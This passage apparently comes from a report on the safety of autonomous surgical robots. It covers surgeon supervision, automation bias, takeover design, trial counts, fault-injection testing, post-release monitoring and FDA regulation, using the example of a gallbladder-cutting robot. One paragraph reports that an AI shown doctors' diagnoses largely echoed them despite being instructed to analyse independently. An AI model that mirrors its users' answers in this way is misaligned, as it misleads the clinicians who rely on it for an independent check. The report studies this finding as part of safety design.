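In the most relevant test of supervision, published in August 2026, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues showed 150 surgeons short clips of real bowel operations (*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*). In three of the five clips, the operating surgeon injured either the pancreas or the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. Half of the participants watched plain video, and half saw an AI overlay that coloured the organ at risk. Participants in both groups clicked when they thought an injury had happened. The researchers marked the 10 to 18 seconds in which the injuring movements took place.

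| Injury | Recognised at any point: plain video | With overlay | Recognised while it was happening: plain video | With overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 77.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

About one surgeon in 20 recognised a ureter injury as it happened, rising to about one in five with the overlay. On the videos without the overlay, surgeons with an advanced qualification in keyhole surgery had no clear advantage. They recognised the routine ureter injury in 15.4% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the other surgeons, but did somewhat better on the other two videos.

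These surgeons knew that some clips contained mistakes, so they were probably more alert than someone watching a robot that has worked properly all month. But they had no control over the instruments, had not seen the rest of the operation, and were told to click after an injury rather than when they feared one, so a real supervisor might object earlier. The study included only three injuries, and the percentages could be very different for other operations. Still, a designer who relies on the surgeon to "step in if something goes wrong" needs better evidence than this that the surgeon will notice the problem.

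The overlay may have helped by drawing attention to an organ that the surgeons were not watching, or by making the anatomy easier to understand, but the study could not separate these effects. A robotic system could also display an overlay. However, if the same network steers the robot and colours the screen, a mislabelled duct will appear in the wrong colour, which gives the surgeon another reason to accept the wrong label.

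### Taking over

There is little direct evidence on how long surgeons need to take over from an autonomous robot. Colan and colleagues reviewed robotic assistants and excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers reported nothing on human factors. The studies they kept mostly measured workload, task time and how much surgeons liked the system.

A designer can at least break the surgeon's response time into parts: noticing the request, understanding the situation, reaching the controls and making the first useful movement. Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that understanding the situation could take the longest. Most of their participants didn't identify a ureter injury within 10 to 18 seconds, even though they were already looking at the screen. A surgeon who has been talking to the anaesthetist will know less about the situation when the request arrives.

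The robot therefore has to be able to hold its safe state long enough for a slow takeover, not just an average one. If half of surgeons could take control within 20 seconds but one in ten needed 90, a grasper that could safely hold an artery for only 30 seconds would put too many patients at risk. The handover message should also describe the patient's condition and the reason for the stop. "Three clips on the left tube, nothing cut, possible second duct behind it" does both, whereas "low confidence" gives the surgeon almost no useful information.

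### Too many alarms and too little practice

Frequent requests for confirmation make each one less informative. The second look described earlier catches 90% of wrong ducts and raises a false alarm on 5% of right ones. In 1,000 operations with 20 wrong ducts, it produces 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. If a better robot picks the wrong duct only twice in 1,000 operations, the same check produces about two true alarms and 50 false ones. If the robot improves but the alarm doesn't, the surgeon learns that alarms are nearly always wrong.

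A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings in prescribing software. Overriding is often reasonable, because many warnings don't apply to the patient, but the habit can carry over to the ones that do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians dismissing alerts and also losing trust sharply after seeing an AI make a mistake, even when its performance was within the expected range. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the gullet also disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

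Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. The best-known evidence is a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done *without* the AI, experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

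The six-point drop is large, about a fifth of the original rate. But the study didn't randomly assign patients, and the two periods may have differed in who came for examination or how busy the clinics were. The study also doesn't show whether the endoscopists lost skill or paid less attention when the usual prompts were missing. Either would be a problem for a surgeon who has to take over from an autonomous system.

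The effect could be worse in surgery, because a robot that handles the easy gallbladder removals and hands over the rest leaves surgeons with the hardest operations and less routine practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is removed. Hospitals could also test qualified surgeons this way, and reserve some routine operations for them to do unaided.

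### When two do better than one

In other studies, humans and machines were more accurate together than either was alone. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested software that checks whether a bundle of nerve fibres is missing from an unborn baby's brain. The software was right in 97% of cases, senior clinicians in 96.8%, and the two together in 98.1%.

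The clinicians gave their own diagnosis and a confidence from 0% to 100%, rather than approving or rejecting the software's answer. Neither judgment could influence the other. A formula averaged the clinician's confidence with the software's probability, so whichever side was surer counted for more. The improvement is small for a comparison on 100 selected cases, where a single case shifts the result by one percentage point.

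Averaging the robot's and surgeon's confidence would be a poor way to decide whether to cut, though. If the robot is 99% sure and the surgeon 60%, the average is almost 80%, and a robot with a lower threshold would cut despite the surgeon's doubts. When a wrong cut is fifty times as bad as stopping, it makes more sense to require both to be sure and to let either one prevent the cut.

Clinicians can also gain from AI when they do see its answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, saw the AI's suggestion after each one, and could then change their minds. No errors were deliberately added to the suggestions. The clinicians corrected 384 mistakes and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Most of this improvement came from the AI's accuracy, since clinicians who switched to its answer were right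 96% of the time.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a similar pattern among 70 doctors. The AI improved doctors' scores on written cases from 75% without it to 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the two combined arrangements, so there was no sign that the doctors' input improved on the AI's own answers.

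These results are consistent with the trials with planted errors. If software is usually right and better than the person, following it raises the average score even if the person never catches an error. But a surgeon who confirms a robot's cut adds safety only by catching the robot's errors, which occur in 2% of operations.

A good AI does not guarantee better human decisions either. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed most of them on chest X-rays, yet they did not improve on average when shown its output, because they gave it too little weight. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. When the AI was unsure, its suggestions made the radiologists worse. A robot designed to ask for help when it is unsure would be asking in those same cases, which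 suggests that it should ask without offering its best guess.

### Designing the request

**Confirmation requests should be rare and well timed.** A surgeon who approved each of SRT-H's 17 tasks in 100 operations a year would answer 1,700 requests to find about two wrong ducts. Two requests per operation, or 200 a year, would be enough, one before the first clip and another during the change from clip applier to scissors, when the robot has to wait anyway. Nobody appears to have compared such schedules on an autonomous surgical robot, so this one is based on the arithmetic and on experience with other alarms.

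To get an independent answer, the robot could show the surgeon an unlabelled image and ask them to mark the cystic duct before it reveals its own label. If the two labels differ, the robot holds off cutting.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this order. In its experiment, 35 emergency, surgical and critical care providers decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI gave its recommendation at the end of each case, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. Providers had already chosen the correct answer in 31 decisions when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they changed only two of those answers. In 12 other decisions, they had not yet answered when the wrong recommendation appeared, and they got six of those wrong.

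People who committed early were also stubborn. When their first answer was wrong and they then saw a correct recommendation, they switched in only 15 of 66 decisions. The researchers didn't assign anyone to answer early, so the early answers may have come from easier cases. In Everett and colleagues' trial, which did randomise the order, doctors chose better final diagnoses and next steps when the AI went first. An independent first answer still seems right for an irreversible cut, because wrongly rejecting the correct duct causes a needless pause, while accepting the wrong one means it gets severed. It would be a worse choice for a defibrillator, where a pause delays the shock.

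The surgeon and the robot must each judge independently of the other. When the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial answered first and pasted their diagnoses into the AI, its list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. This happened even though the researchers had instructed it to do its own analysis. A robot should therefore finalize its label before it receives the surgeon's answer.

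Hiding the label isn't enough if the surgeon has spent half an hour watching the robot dissect towards one tube. A cholangiogram, or a second surgeon who hasn't seen the dissection, would provide a more independent check.

**The system should show the evidence and the alternative interpretation.** Showing evidence alone may not improve decisions much. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, a display that only organised the patient's information raised the odds of a correct decision by 26%, which could easily be due to chance. Adding a recommendation raised them by 80%. The team suggests that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider in a way that organised information alone did not.

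If the other reading is the software's own second choice, it gives only weak protection against the software's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, help based on the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant.

Outside opinions have done better. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, half of it deliberately wrong. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. *Artificial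 Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes surgeons who rated AI answers to difficult heart cases and then read experts' answers. Afterward, they withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and newly granted it in 2.6%, so their first ratings had been too generous more often than too harsh.

For the duct, the screen could ask about each of the three safety conditions separately, with its definition, and then present the strongest case that the tube is the common bile duct. It could ask, "Could this tube continue behind the gallbladder towards the liver?", which the surgeon can investigate by moving the camera. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study conducted outside the operating room, found that reflective questions made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely to when it was wrong.

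**The surgeon should have alternatives to confirming.** A surgeon who can press only "confirm" or "cancel the robot" will feel pressure to confirm. The screen should also offer another look, a cholangiogram, a call to a colleague and a bail-out procedure. The system should never treat silence as consent. In a study by Mastrianni and colleagues, some participants worried that going against the AI would make their team distrust them or expose them to legal trouble. One surgical trainee expected to be more afraid to disagree in a real emergency.

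Hospitals already use a version of this pause for human teams. Mascagni and colleagues describe the StOP? protocol, in which the surgeon halts the operation to summarise progress, explain the next steps and invite concerns. Studies have linked the protocol to better communication. Mascagni and colleagues also note that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist works much better when teams engage with it than when they complete it mechanically. A confirmation screen is likely to have the same weakness. No one has tested whether any of these options would lead surgeons to stop an autonomous robot more often, and at the right times.

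The log should include the surgeon's first answer, the robot's label and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for AI-assisted scans, and should list them in order. Reviewers can't tell from a log that contains only "surgeon confirmed" whether the surgeon independently chose the same duct or changed a correct answer to match the robot's. They should also check the video instead of relying on the log, and include operations that went well, because an operation will usually go well even if the surgeon approves without looking.

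## Testing before use and watching for harm afterwards

Reviewing logs catches a robot's mistakes only after patients have been exposed to them. Before anyone uses the robot on a patient, its makers need evidence from a great many trials that wrong cuts are rare.

### How many trials a cut demands

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, completed the clipping and cutting steps on all eight of its test gallbladders. That looks like a perfect record, but a robot that failed one time in ten would also get through eight in a row 43% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the unsafe calibration cases. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of *n* successes in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

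*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For larger numbers of trials this is close to 3/*n*, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

Just to show that its robot's rate of wrong cuts is within the surgeons' range of 0.3% to 0.7%, a team would need about 598 trials without a wrong cut. If one trial had a wrong cut, the team would need about 950 in total.

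*CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify learned policies, uses the same two settings as Learn-then-Test: an acceptable failure rate and a confidence level. With an acceptable rate of 0.5% and 95% confidence, 598 trials are needed. Lowering the confidence to 90% reduces this to 460, while raising the acceptable rate to 1% instead reduces it to 299. A team short of trials will therefore be tempted to raise the acceptable rate, which allows more patients to be hurt.

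Counting tasks instead of gallbladders doesn't lower the upper bound on how often the whole procedure fails. SRT-H's eight runs contained 136 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But a robot that fails 2.2% of tasks would fail somewhere in the 17-task sequence 31% of the time, the same upper bound as before. Even at 99% success per task, the whole sequence succeeds only about 84% of the time. For the sequence to fail only 0.5% of the time, each task would have to succeed 99.97% of the time. Pooling the tasks also mixes cuts with harmless returns to a resting position. Only 16 of the 136 tasks were cuts, and 16 cuts without a failure leave an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate per cut.

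The formula assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator. Six hundred cuts on phantoms from one mould would test the robot's movements thoroughly but would barely test how well it handles different anatomy. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the trials. Even 598 more gallbladders selected the way SRT-H's were would not show how the robot performs on patients with abnormal anatomy.

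### From simulation to live animals

Surgical researchers have a standard sequence of stages for building up evidence, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study). *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains that surgery needs its own sequence because results depend on the operator, the technique keeps changing in the early years, and patients and surgeons often have strong preferences that make randomisation hard. Marcus, Ramirez, Khan and a large group of co-authors (2024) adapted IDEAL for robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*. In the table, stage 0 covers everything before the first patient.

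| Test | IDEAL stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | Failures across thousands of varied scenes | Whether real tissue behaves like the model |
| Ex vivo tissue | 0 | Errors with real tissue and instruments | Bleeding, breathing and healing |
| Live animals | 0 | Bleeding, movement and early complications | Human anatomy and disease, or rare failures |
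| Silent running beside a surgeon | Before live use | Wrong labels in real patients | The effects of the robot's own movements |
| Supervised first use | 1 and 2a | Problems with set-up and handover | Rare injuries |
| Wider trials | 2b and 3 | Differences between hospitals, and between robot and surgeon | Very rare or late harm |
| Monitoring after release | 4 | Rare harm, and decline over time | The cause of a single injury |

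Few robots have reached the later stages of this sequence. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* found 129 studies up to May 2022, all at stage 0. Robots that surgeons steer have also often reached hospitals with gaps in their evidence. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* rated 17 robots that work through several incisions and found one fully evaluated at stage 4 and two at stage 3.

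Testing in simulation can reveal dangers that testing against recordings misses. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs for their rabbit policy by running each one 16 times in a simulator. When they retrained more of the vision network, the policy predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far from its port rose from 6% to 69%. Selecting the version with the best accuracy on recordings would have meant selecting the most dangerous one. The simulator also gave an early warning about the network that estimated the phase of the operation. When the policy was given the correct phase, 81% of runs completed the approach safely, but only 25% did with the network's estimate.

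The same simulator poorly predicted how often excessive strain would actually occur. The chosen design strained too far in 19% of simulated runs but never in about 18 minutes of control on a rabbit cadaver. The team had given the simulated organs typical stiffness values without fitting them to the specimen. A simulator like this is useful for choosing between designs, but not for estimating how often patients would be injured.

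A team can also use the simulator to search for conditions in which the system is likely to fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) maps the conditions at which a robot's success rate falls to 50%, and it passes a grasping policy only if the policy meets all five limits, including no collisions. A 50% boundary is much too lenient for a cut, so the search should look for conditions in which wrong cuts exceed something like 0.5%. The results should be kept out of the 598-trial calculation, because the search deliberately picks hard cases and the calculation requires cases that resemble the patients the system will treat.

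Testing only on a phantom can miss differences between designs that appear on real tissue. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robots to cut a clipped duct or artery, using phantom demonstrations either alone or together with surgical videos. They ran each policy 20 times on a phantom, on normal ex vivo gallbladders, and on abnormal ones in which the duct and artery had switched sides or were not fully dissected. Adding the videos raised average success by 3 percentage points on the phantom, 42 on normal tissue and 23 on abnormal tissue. Policies trained without the videos also targeted the wrong tube more often.

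Twenty trials are too few to compare results closely. For example, if a policy made 14 successful cuts on normal tissue and 10 on abnormal tissue, the difference could be due to chance. The scoring also groups timeouts with behaviour likely to damage tissue. A safety test should count wrong cuts separately, because a timeout does not injure anyone.

Live animals bleed, breathe and heal, so they can reveal problems that dead tissue can't. Yee and colleagues watched their rabbits for a week, but a bile duct may take months to narrow after an injury. They had one failure in four animals, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 75%. Nobody should operate on 598 animals to reduce that bound to 0.5%, so researchers have to use animal experiments to look for complications rather than to establish a failure rate.

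### Unberath on testing across varied scenes

In November 2026, Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, described how his team tests robots that choose their own movements. According to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), the team records a real operating room and builds a three-dimensional replica of it. Software can show the room from any position a robot's camera might occupy, and researchers can vary the task without booking the room.

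In Unberath's example, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects left after a procedure. The team tried variations in the replica, selected a version of the software, and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. The physical run could reveal conditions that the replica had not captured.

For machines that follow a fixed plan, such as some used in eye surgery and orthopaedics, much of the safety evidence is accurate calibration and repeatable movement. An adaptive robot also needs tests across the anatomy, situations and rooms it may encounter. Unberath said that the way people think about safety "changes dramatically" for such a system.

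This is a good argument for variety, but bottles are a much easier subject than a gallbladder because they keep their shape and a robot that misses one can try again. Unberath also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. A wrong cut is most likely when tissue is inflamed or bleeding, so a replica of that scene would have to predict how the tissue stretches and how the blood spreads.

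### Running silently, then operating on patients

In silent running, the software runs during real operations and records what it would have done, but nobody in the room sees its output. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, recommend silent running before live use where feasible. They also want teams to set the thresholds for continuing or stopping before they tune the software, so nobody can move a threshold to fit the results.

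The gallbladder robot's software would label the duct just before the surgeon clips it, and reviewers would then compare the label with a cholangiogram or the completed dissection. A hospital that removes 200 gallbladders a year would need three years to collect 598 cases, but ten such hospitals would need less than four months. The study should include every operation, especially those in which the surgeon abandoned the planned procedure, because the SAGES competition excluded them.

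Silent running can't test how a robot would handle the views its own dissection creates, because the surgeon does the dissection. A robot that pulls harder or clears tissue in a different order will create views that never appeared in the study, and it might pull the common bile duct into line with the gallbladder. Silent running also can't test whether a surgeon would notice the robot's error.

The first operations provide little statistical evidence of safety. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* puts the number of stage 1 patients in single digits, all highly selected. Nine operations without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. Those patients' safety has to depend on an independent check before every cut, such as a cholangiogram, and on a surgeon who is ready to take over. The early operations can show how long takeovers last and whether the people in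 the room understand the robot's requests.

*No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* describes stage 2a as a period when the team works towards a stable version with a small group of selected patients. Three hundred operations without problems on the old software and 300 on the new can't be counted as 600 if the update could have changed how the robot labels ducts. Saini and colleagues therefore want a locked version for the main comparison and each major update sent back to an earlier stage.

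In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for SAGES, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) argue that the burden of proof should reflect how irreversible surgery is. They put any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself in their highest risk class and call for multi-phase trials, but they leave the number of procedures unspecified, writing only "X".

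Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.5% of gallbladder operations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot doubles this rate, a randomised trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group. Guzman and colleagues want evidence that software highlighting the critical view of safety reduces bile duct injuries. To have the same chance of detecting that the software halves the rate, a trial would need about 9,400 patients in each group. Few device makers will run trials of that size before release, so much of the evidence on injuries will have to come from registries afterwards.

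### Testing whether the robot stops

Most robot experiments count completed tasks, which can penalise a robot for stopping correctly. Chen and colleagues, for example, counted any trial longer than 40 seconds as a failure. When the duct was not fully dissected, the safest response might have been to stop and ask for help, but a robot that did so would have scored the same as one that hurt the tissue.

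To test whether a robot stops when it should, a team has to give it reasons to stop. One way is fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors into a working system. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes earlier work that added bias and noise to a robot's position signals. The outcome depended critically on whether the fault occurred during planning or movement. A team should therefore repeat each fault before the robot chooses a tube, while the scissors approach, and when the blades are open around the duct. With blunt blades, the team could continue the test through the closing movement without destroying the specimen.

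For the gallbladder robot, a test plan might include:

| Change to the scene | Correct response | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the camera image | Stop before the scissors reach the duct | The robot continues on an old image |
| Shift the reported tool position by 5 mm | Detect the mismatch with the camera and stop | The robot cuts in the wrong place |
| Switch the duct and artery, or add a second duct | Hold the cut and ask | The robot cuts without asking |
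| Cover the duct with blood | Hold the cut and keep suction running | The robot cuts from memory |
| Change nothing | Continue | None, but any stop here is needless |

The team can use the unchanged scenes to detect a robot that stops every time. The team should also record when each stop happens and what the instruments do next. A stop counts as missed if the blades have already closed or if the robot lets go of a bleeding artery when it stops.

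The arithmetic for successful cuts also applies to these counts. With no missed stops in 300 faults, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%. If the 300 faults are split evenly among ten kinds, each kind gets only 30 trials and its upper bound is 9.5%. It makes sense to use most of the trials for faults that could lead directly to a wrong cut.

### After release

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The surgeon still holds the instruments, but an incorrect position on the screen can lead to an irreversible injury. Its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examines what followed.

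In the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where the system had allegedly shown instruments in the wrong place. The injuries included a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base, and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

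Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence linked the device or its AI to any injury.

The reports can't establish whether AI caused the rise from eight reports to 100. They are often incomplete, and the FDA sometimes receives several for one incident. They also don't show how many operations used the device. If surgeons used it ten times as often in the later period, heavier use could explain most of the rise. Some of the additional reports may also reflect greater awareness, or faults in parts of the system unrelated to AI. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but an investigator would need the number of operations in each period and the logs from each injury.

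The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units on which one software version showed the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong place. The listed cause is a software design change, with no mention of AI. Acclarent told customers to stop using the instrument with that software version until they had installed a new one. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately shift the tool position, is meant to catch this kind of error before release.

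Reports can also overstate a problem. Reuters found at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one event, though it was assessing its own product.

Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence, because a company has acknowledged a fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, but this overstates the number of separate faults because the team counted a recall once for each device it covered. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

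Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, the results were also compatible with no effect. The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, which supports testing the robot together with its users. About three quarters of the devices in this study were for radiology, so neither recall rate can be applied to a surgical robot.

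A hospital that uses a gallbladder robot can collect better data than this by recording every operation, including the uneventful ones. Suppose the robot is used in 2,000 operations a year and the expected injury rate is 0.5%, which is ten injuries a year. An alarm set at 16 injuries in a year would detect a doubling of the rate about 84% of the time, but only after at least 16 people had been injured. If the rate had not changed, the alarm would still go off by chance in about 5% of years.

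Counting near misses gives an earlier warning than counting cases of harm. If the robot normally proposes the wrong duct in 2% of operations, 500 operations should produce ten wrong proposals. The same alarm threshold of 16 would detect a doubling of that rate in a quarter of the time, provided someone checks the proposals against independent evidence. If reviewers count only the errors that surgeons notice, a rise in automation bias will look like an improvement in the robot, because surgeons will notice fewer of its errors.

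Saini and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance what will trigger an alert, a halt or a return to an earlier software version. Guzman and colleagues go further and propose automatic shutdown triggers for high-risk systems. For a surgical robot, the shutdown should normally take effect before the next patient, because switching the robot off during an operation could leave a patient with a clamped artery and no one ready to take over.

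## What device regulators require

A maker can skip the large trials and shutdown triggers unless a rule requires them. Neither the United States nor the European Union has written rules specifically for a robot that decides which duct to cut, so its maker would have to work from the rules for surgical instruments, automatic drug delivery and medical software. These rules differ in whether they treat irreversible harm separately, whether they require a person to approve an action, and what they require when a sensor fails.

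### How the FDA classes surgical robots

The FDA puts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Most surgical robots reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device type with its own "special controls". Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly.

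All 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found were in Class II, 44 through the 510(k) pathway and five through De Novo. The FDA set this precedent in 1993, when it cleared AESOP, a robot that positions the surgical camera, as a Class II device. The FDA clearance record still lists the da Vinci X and Xi under regulation 876.1500, which MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* identifies as the rule for endoscopes and their accessories.

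These classifications assume that a surgeon is in control. In *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the FDA describes such a device as "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". One entry in the FDA's *Product Classification* database specifies arms "controlled by a qualified surgeon", and another describes a hip-surgery robot that works "under user supervision". A robot that chose a duct and cut it by itself would not fit the first entry, but it might fit the second if a surgeon was watching.

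Irreversibility alone doesn't put a device in Class III. AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate, is in Class II although nobody can put back the tissue it removes. The special controls in *§ 876.4350 Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal* include:

- clinical testing that evaluates all adverse events
- animal tests showing controlled cutting without injury to neighbouring tissue
- measurements of how accurately and repeatably the jet hits its target
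- training for doctors on how to override or stop the cutting

A gallbladder robot would need all of AquaBeam's special controls, but they don't cover its main weakness, which is telling one structure from another. They don't test for this because AquaBeam follows a treatment map made beforehand.

Adding autonomous functions can change a device's regulatory class. Agler warns manufacturers that a Class II device may then require premarket approval (PMA). Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at autonomy levels 4 and 5 will be placed in Class III, and they worry that the extra time and money needed would shut out smaller companies.

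They also describe the opposite danger, "predicate creep", in which each new device closely resembles the last but the final one is very different from the first. The FDA has already cleared Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves the camera by itself to follow an instrument. A later product might suggest which duct to clip, and the one after that might clip it. Each step can look small, but the last device would injure the patient if it mislabeled the duct.

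The FDA may not issue specific guidance soon. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts robotically-assisted surgical devices on an "Under Construction" list, separate from its A and B lists of planned guidance. Until it does, a manufacturer can ask the agency questions through a pre-submission. Written feedback usually takes 70 days, according to Agler.

### What the FDA expects when a sensor fails

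The FDA's fullest advice on failing sensors is in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers insulin pumps, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and other devices that automatically control a body function by measuring something in the patient and adjusting the delivery of energy or a substance in response. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding.

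Under the guidance, makers should consider sensors that drift, respond late or pick up interference from surgical equipment, and work out what the control software will do when the signal is poor or missing. For some devices, that means switching to a backup sensor or to a fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault. Control-IQ, for example, returns to a preset insulin rate.

A gallbladder robot probably falls outside this guidance because it doesn't keep a body function at a target level. The guidance's advice on fallback modes would still help if a camera froze or the position signal was lost. It would help less if the robot mislabelled a duct, because a fallback mode starts only after the device detects a fault. If the common bile duct has been pulled into the cystic duct's usual place, the robot could mislabel it while every sensor is working normally.

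The FDA's advice on indirect measurements is closer to the robot's problem. A machine that gives oxygen to newborns is meant to control the oxygen in arterial blood, but it relies on a pulse oximeter on the skin because continuous blood sampling may be impossible. The FDA wants the maker to establish how closely the two measurements agree across the intended patients. For the robot, the label from the camera image is an indirect measurement of where the duct leads. By the same reasoning, its maker should compare labels with cholangiograms or completed dissections, including in inflamed gallbladders.

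The FDA also points out that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough for an automatic control loop. For example, a duct label could be reliable enough to show a surgeon but too unreliable to trigger the scissors automatically.

This approach does not require a person to approve each adjustment. The FDA considers it a benefit that these devices can act when manual control would be too slow. It also treats the user's reduced role as a hazard to analyse, citing complacency, automation bias, lost awareness of the patient's condition and loss of skill. It recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a fault occurs and the device enters its fallback mode. For surgical robots, such records would provide the takeover times that are now largely missing.

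Makers should also define and implement entrance criteria, the conditions for starting an automatic mode. The rabbit experiment's check on starting positions would fall short of this, because the surgeon could go ahead after a failed check.

### Software that only advises

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, but only if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains them. Software that colours the ducts on a screen and leaves the cutting to the surgeon fails the first criterion because it analyses medical images.

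The fourth criterion requires that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails it, because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have enough time. Several of its examples come in pairs:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart disease events | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
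| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates mortality 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The FDA looks mainly at the kind of data the software uses and whether a professional has time to disagree, rather than whether the treatment can be undone. Lung transplants and the back-pain pathway are both in the left column, even though a transplant can't be undone and the pathway may lead to a spinal surgeon.

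A useful check takes time, but having enough time doesn't guarantee one, as the Pakistani trial with planted errors showed. The law does account for severity by letting the government bring excluded software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Planned changes to the software

A robot's maker will want to retrain its network as recordings accumulate. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. The plan contains the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Under its guidance on AI software (FDA, 2024; reissued August 2025), the FDA assesses the plan with the original submission, so the maker doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan describes.

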